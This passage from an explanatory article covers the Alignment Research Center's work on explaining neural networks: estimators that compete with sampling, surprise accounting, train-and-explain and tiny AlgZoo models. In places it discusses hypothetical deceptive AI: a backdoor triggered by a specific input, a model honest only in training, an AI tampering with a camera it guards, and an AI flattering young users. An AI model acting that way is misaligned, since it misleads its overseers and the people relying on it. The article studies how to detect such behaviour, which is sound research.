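For the soundness clause, let a be the highest mean loss that counts as low. A batch of 1,000 texts can have a mean loss of at most a only if at least 500 of them have a loss of at most 2a. Suppose a random transformer has a loss of at most 2a on no more than one text in 1,000. A random batch then passes with probability below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 1000⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 2^−3,983. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ certificates, so the chance that any of them works is below 2^−2,980. This bound holds for a randomly chosen list, so almost any list would work.

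The transformer version is therefore almost certainly true if the text-generating process is fast, but the certificate only specifies the test questions. This version has the same defect as ARC's first draft for circuits, in which ten test runs were enough.

Low average loss is too easy to check by sampling, and it permits rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. ARC would like to train this behaviour out of the model even if nobody can factor the number. No random test would include that input, but a description of the model's internal check might reveal the danger. A model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training could also have the same training loss as an honest one. ARC hopes that an explanation of the low loss would distinguish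 the two models. The commenter's version does not require the certificate to distinguish them.

### When the explanation is a table of facts

Another commenter asked whether it would count as an explanation to say that the network has learned a compressed lookup table of its training data and interpolates between the entries. The explanation would have to include the whole table, because it could not refer to the data. The commenter already expected something like this to be roughly true of language models and thought confirming it would do little for safety, since the learned rules could still combine in dangerous ways.

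ARC answered that such facts would be part of the explanation. Its best guess was that an explanation models the distribution of the network's activations, the values its neurons take. The network has learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", so the model of its activations would learn this too. ARC said it had not fully worked this out.

Surprise accounting, described earlier, gives a test for when a table is an adequate explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Selecting a network that has memorised random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions takes about 1,000 bits of optimisation, and a table of those answers contains 1,000 bits of surprise. The table fully explains this network because no shorter explanation exists.

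A network that adds any two three-digit numbers cannot be storing a table of the sums if it has only 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each. Its weights hold 320,000 bits, while a table of all million sums contains about 11 million bits of surprise. An explanation of the network therefore has to describe how it adds.

The commenter also objected that modelling activations on a dataset misses the harder problems of alignment. They gave the example of young people who treat an AI as a mentor, and whose questionable ideas it validates too readily. The problem might be obvious to someone who met them but hard to infer from any dataset. This objection applies more to ARC's wider plans than to the conjecture, because even a complete account of a network's computation would not provide a standard for judging its outputs.

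### Averaging over training runs

ARC's matching sampling principle, in its main form, promises a helpful explanation for every setting of the parameters but no way to find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore also gives a "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed determines both the initial weights and the random choice of training examples. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation π and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator G must meet the same conditions as in the main form, except that the bound on its squared error is now an average over seeds s as well as contexts c:

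E_{c,s}[(G − E_x[M])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x(M)].

This version of the principle replaces the average over random networks with an average over the networks that a particular training method produces. It also accounts for the time explanation takes. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining the network takes twice as long as training it alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The main form of the principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can find the worst parameters and E can find the most helpful explanation.

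Because E has the seed, it can follow everything T does. If T trains a network and then disguises it, E can analyze the undisguised network and record the random choices T used to disguise it.

A bound on the average error over seeds still allows large errors for some seeds, and a developer usually trains only one large model. By Markov's inequality, at most 1 per cent of seeds can have a squared error more than 100 times the bound, so for the other 99 per cent the typical error is at most ten times what the bound allows. The principle gives no further guarantee for the remaining 1 per cent.

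### Weights chosen for bad luck

A training algorithm can also select for luck, in which case E may have information that it cannot prove briefly. In ARC's example, the algorithm tries many random settings of θ until it finds an especially unlucky one, whose average output is far from the value expected from its structure. E can report that the weights are unlucky because it has information about the search, but it has no short proof of this, so G has to accept the report without one.

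Suppose each setting of θ gives an unrelated random function from 20-bit inputs to 0 or 1. The share of 1s varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points. If T examines a million settings and keeps the one with the most 1s, its share will typically be about 50.24 per cent. An estimator that uses only the fact that the function looks random will estimate 50 per cent. Sampling becomes more accurate than this after about 44,000 runs, enough to check only 4 per cent of the inputs. If E also gives G the fact that these weights produced the most 1s of a million settings, G can estimate 50.24 per cent, which will typically be within about 0.01 points of the true share.

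If G had to verify the explanation, ARC would allow it |θ| times as much time, where |θ| is the number of bits in the parameters. The most extreme of 2ᵏ random functions differs from the average by roughly √k standard deviations, so sampling about one input in k is enough to detect the difference. With k times as much time, G could run every input and would not need to rely on E. ARC does not expect this much extra computation to be feasible in practice.

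The no-coincidence conjecture requires its verifier to reject almost every random circuit whatever certificate it receives, so a certificate can come from an untrustworthy source. In the train-and-explain version, however, the accuracy guarantee applies only to explanations that E produces. ARC accepts this because it ultimately wants accuracy on average over the randomness of training, and the guarantee provides that even if G cannot check the explanation.

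### Which facts need explaining

David Matolcsi, the former ARC theorist who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that anyone could specify what E should explain. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which no explanation confined to the network could include. ARC has to accept the pairing as an unexplained regularity in the training data. But if it accepts too many such regularities, it might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which could conceal deception.

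He also worries about how E would divide its limited time, a problem he calls capacity allocation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory connecting them. An explainer rewarded for deeper explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. This could take far longer than training the model, and the explainer might never reach the facts relevant to deception.

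One reply in 2025 was that training already solves a similar problem, since gradient descent somehow determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others. A well-designed measure of explanations could follow the same choices. Matolcsi was not convinced, because a model can allocate its capacity to whatever improves its performance, whereas the explainer has to uncover scheming even when the scheming doesn't improve performance.

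In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC described a bolder aim for the organization: to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to learn from observation only facts about an unknown source of data. ARC had previously considered treating some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as unexplained regularities. Under the new aim, an estimator should predict how much losing a queen lowers a model's chance of beating a given opponent, and do so more accurately than playing out games would.

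The same reply says that ARC no longer seems to need capacity allocation to explain the network itself. The explanation would cover all the structure the network has learned and be about as long as the network. G would handle unstructured details by computing for longer, so E would not have to select the important ones. Answering a very specific question that takes n bits to state might require another n bits of advice.

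This also bears on Matolcsi's worry about pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He found it daunting that ARC would have to explain the model's low loss at that stage in a way that could later explain any particular behaviour. Under the newer plan, one explanation should help answer typical questions about the network from the start. The researcher concedes that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

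On deception, the researcher argues that "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, whereas "Obama follows Barack" is simple. A method that favours simple facts about the data would therefore not accept the model's good behaviour as one of them. This criterion is reasonable, but E would still have to find the alternative explanation, and the criterion does not provide a way to do so.

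Tools outside the network raise the problem again. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success must include the fact that the Python interpreter works. ARC plans to learn such facts by predicting what the environment does, and to model roughly the same facts that the AI has learned. In its 2026 reply, ARC acknowledges that a question about capacity allocation remains, and that it has given this area less attention. In another reply, ARC at first treated empirical regularities as a problem for later, but then agreed that no realistic application to alignment can avoid them, since any realistic model learns from real data.

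Matolcsi's last difficulty concerns explanations that appeal to goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because competent employees want to put it there, even if we do not know how they do it. But suppose an AI has to guard a diamond, and we explain why the camera shows a diamond by saying that the AI is competent and wants the camera to show one. This explanation fits equally well if the AI has tampered with the camera. Matolcsi did not see how ARC would distinguish acceptable explanations of this kind from unacceptable ones. The 2026 reply agrees that if an AI builds another AI to do the job, ARC's methods cannot guarantee that the new one is aligned.

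### From random weights to trained weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, which proves a claim for a base case and then shows that it still holds after each further step. ARC regards its results on wide random networks as part of the base case, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after every training step, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

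Cumulant propagation tracks mainly low-order deviations from a Gaussian distribution, but training can make particular high-order deviations important. The explanation would have to include a list of those deviations, and the estimator would then track them.

ARC instead proposes changing the reference distribution as training proceeds. Suppose training adds a pattern to a random 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, where the pattern's entry in row i and column j is uᵢ × vⱼ. The resulting matrix could be extremely unlikely as a draw of independent random weights, but it is typical of the distribution "this pattern plus random noise". Describing the pattern takes 2,048 numbers, while the full matrix has more than a million. An estimator that worked for typical draws from the new distribution could handle the trained weights.

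The Alignment Research Center describes this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. It draws on sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which an object is a typical member. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, and a short program can describe that set.

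ARC does not think the idea works exactly as stated. A network might begin by running its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The useful structure could then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

In one small experiment, ARC mechanistically estimated how much a student network's outputs differed from those of another network of a different width, and trained the student to reduce this estimate. The method did not outperform ordinary training, but it does show that gradient descent can use mechanistic estimates. However, the accuracy of these estimates depends on the weights being random, and each training step moves the student further from random weights.

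*Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first serious attempt at trained weights, which concerned networks with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into this layer are random, and training adjusts only the weights from it to the single output. The estimator has to match sampling on average over the random first layer but for every possible second layer. ARC also wants a fast algorithm that produces the explanation from the full record of training.

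A badly chosen second layer can make high-order cumulants the largest, so cumulant propagation does not solve this problem. ARC instead approximates the output neuron's weighted sum by a polynomial in the inputs and expands that polynomial in Hermite polynomials. The coefficients determine all the cumulants of the weighted sum. With suitable scaling, the weighted sum's variance equals the total of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term. Higher cumulants are infinite sums of more complicated products of coefficients.

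The explanation supplies the coefficients, which ARC believes E can learn during training. They fit in the explanation only if the hidden layer is wide enough, since a network with 100 inputs has 171,700 distinct coefficients of degree 3 alone. The remaining difficulty is adding up the infinite sums. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but when ARC reported this work in 2025, it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme widths. ARC called the progress substantial but the setting fairly narrow, and noted that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

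### Very small trained models

AlgZoo tests the same goals on networks in which training adjusts all the weights. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has mostly studied recurrent networks whose task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update their hidden neurons after each.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
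|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full understanding, far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling, probably full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explained some neurons, no adequate estimate |

The smallest model only has to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The difference between its two outputs has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹, so the model is wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

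ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation: 14 from checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing coefficients in the four regions, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much selection to make the coefficients agree. ARC also used the analysis to write down weights, all +1 or −1, that give the right answer every time.

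Checking every region does not scale to longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The explanation's total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter model, then built an improved version with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

In the 432-parameter model, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. The other three involve the maximum with at most one recent number left out. These values are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the new maximum. Using this idea, ARC built a model with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 per cent of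 the time.

But ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those of its own version. The remaining 11 neurons are mostly densely connected, and the small errors in each approximation add up. Knowing a good way to do the task was therefore not enough to predict how often the trained model gets it right. This accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling, since 10,000 random lists give it to within about 0.2 percentage points.

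ARC has posed an open challenge to match the performance of sampling on this model, and says that success would be a major breakthrough. Since one estimate could be close by chance, ARC would judge a method by its average error over models trained from different seeds or, to save computation, over noisy copies of the same model. The task involves no facts about the outside world, so empirical regularities could not explain a failure. The estimation methods ARC has published since AlgZoo are for random networks and random products, and its public contest also uses random networks.
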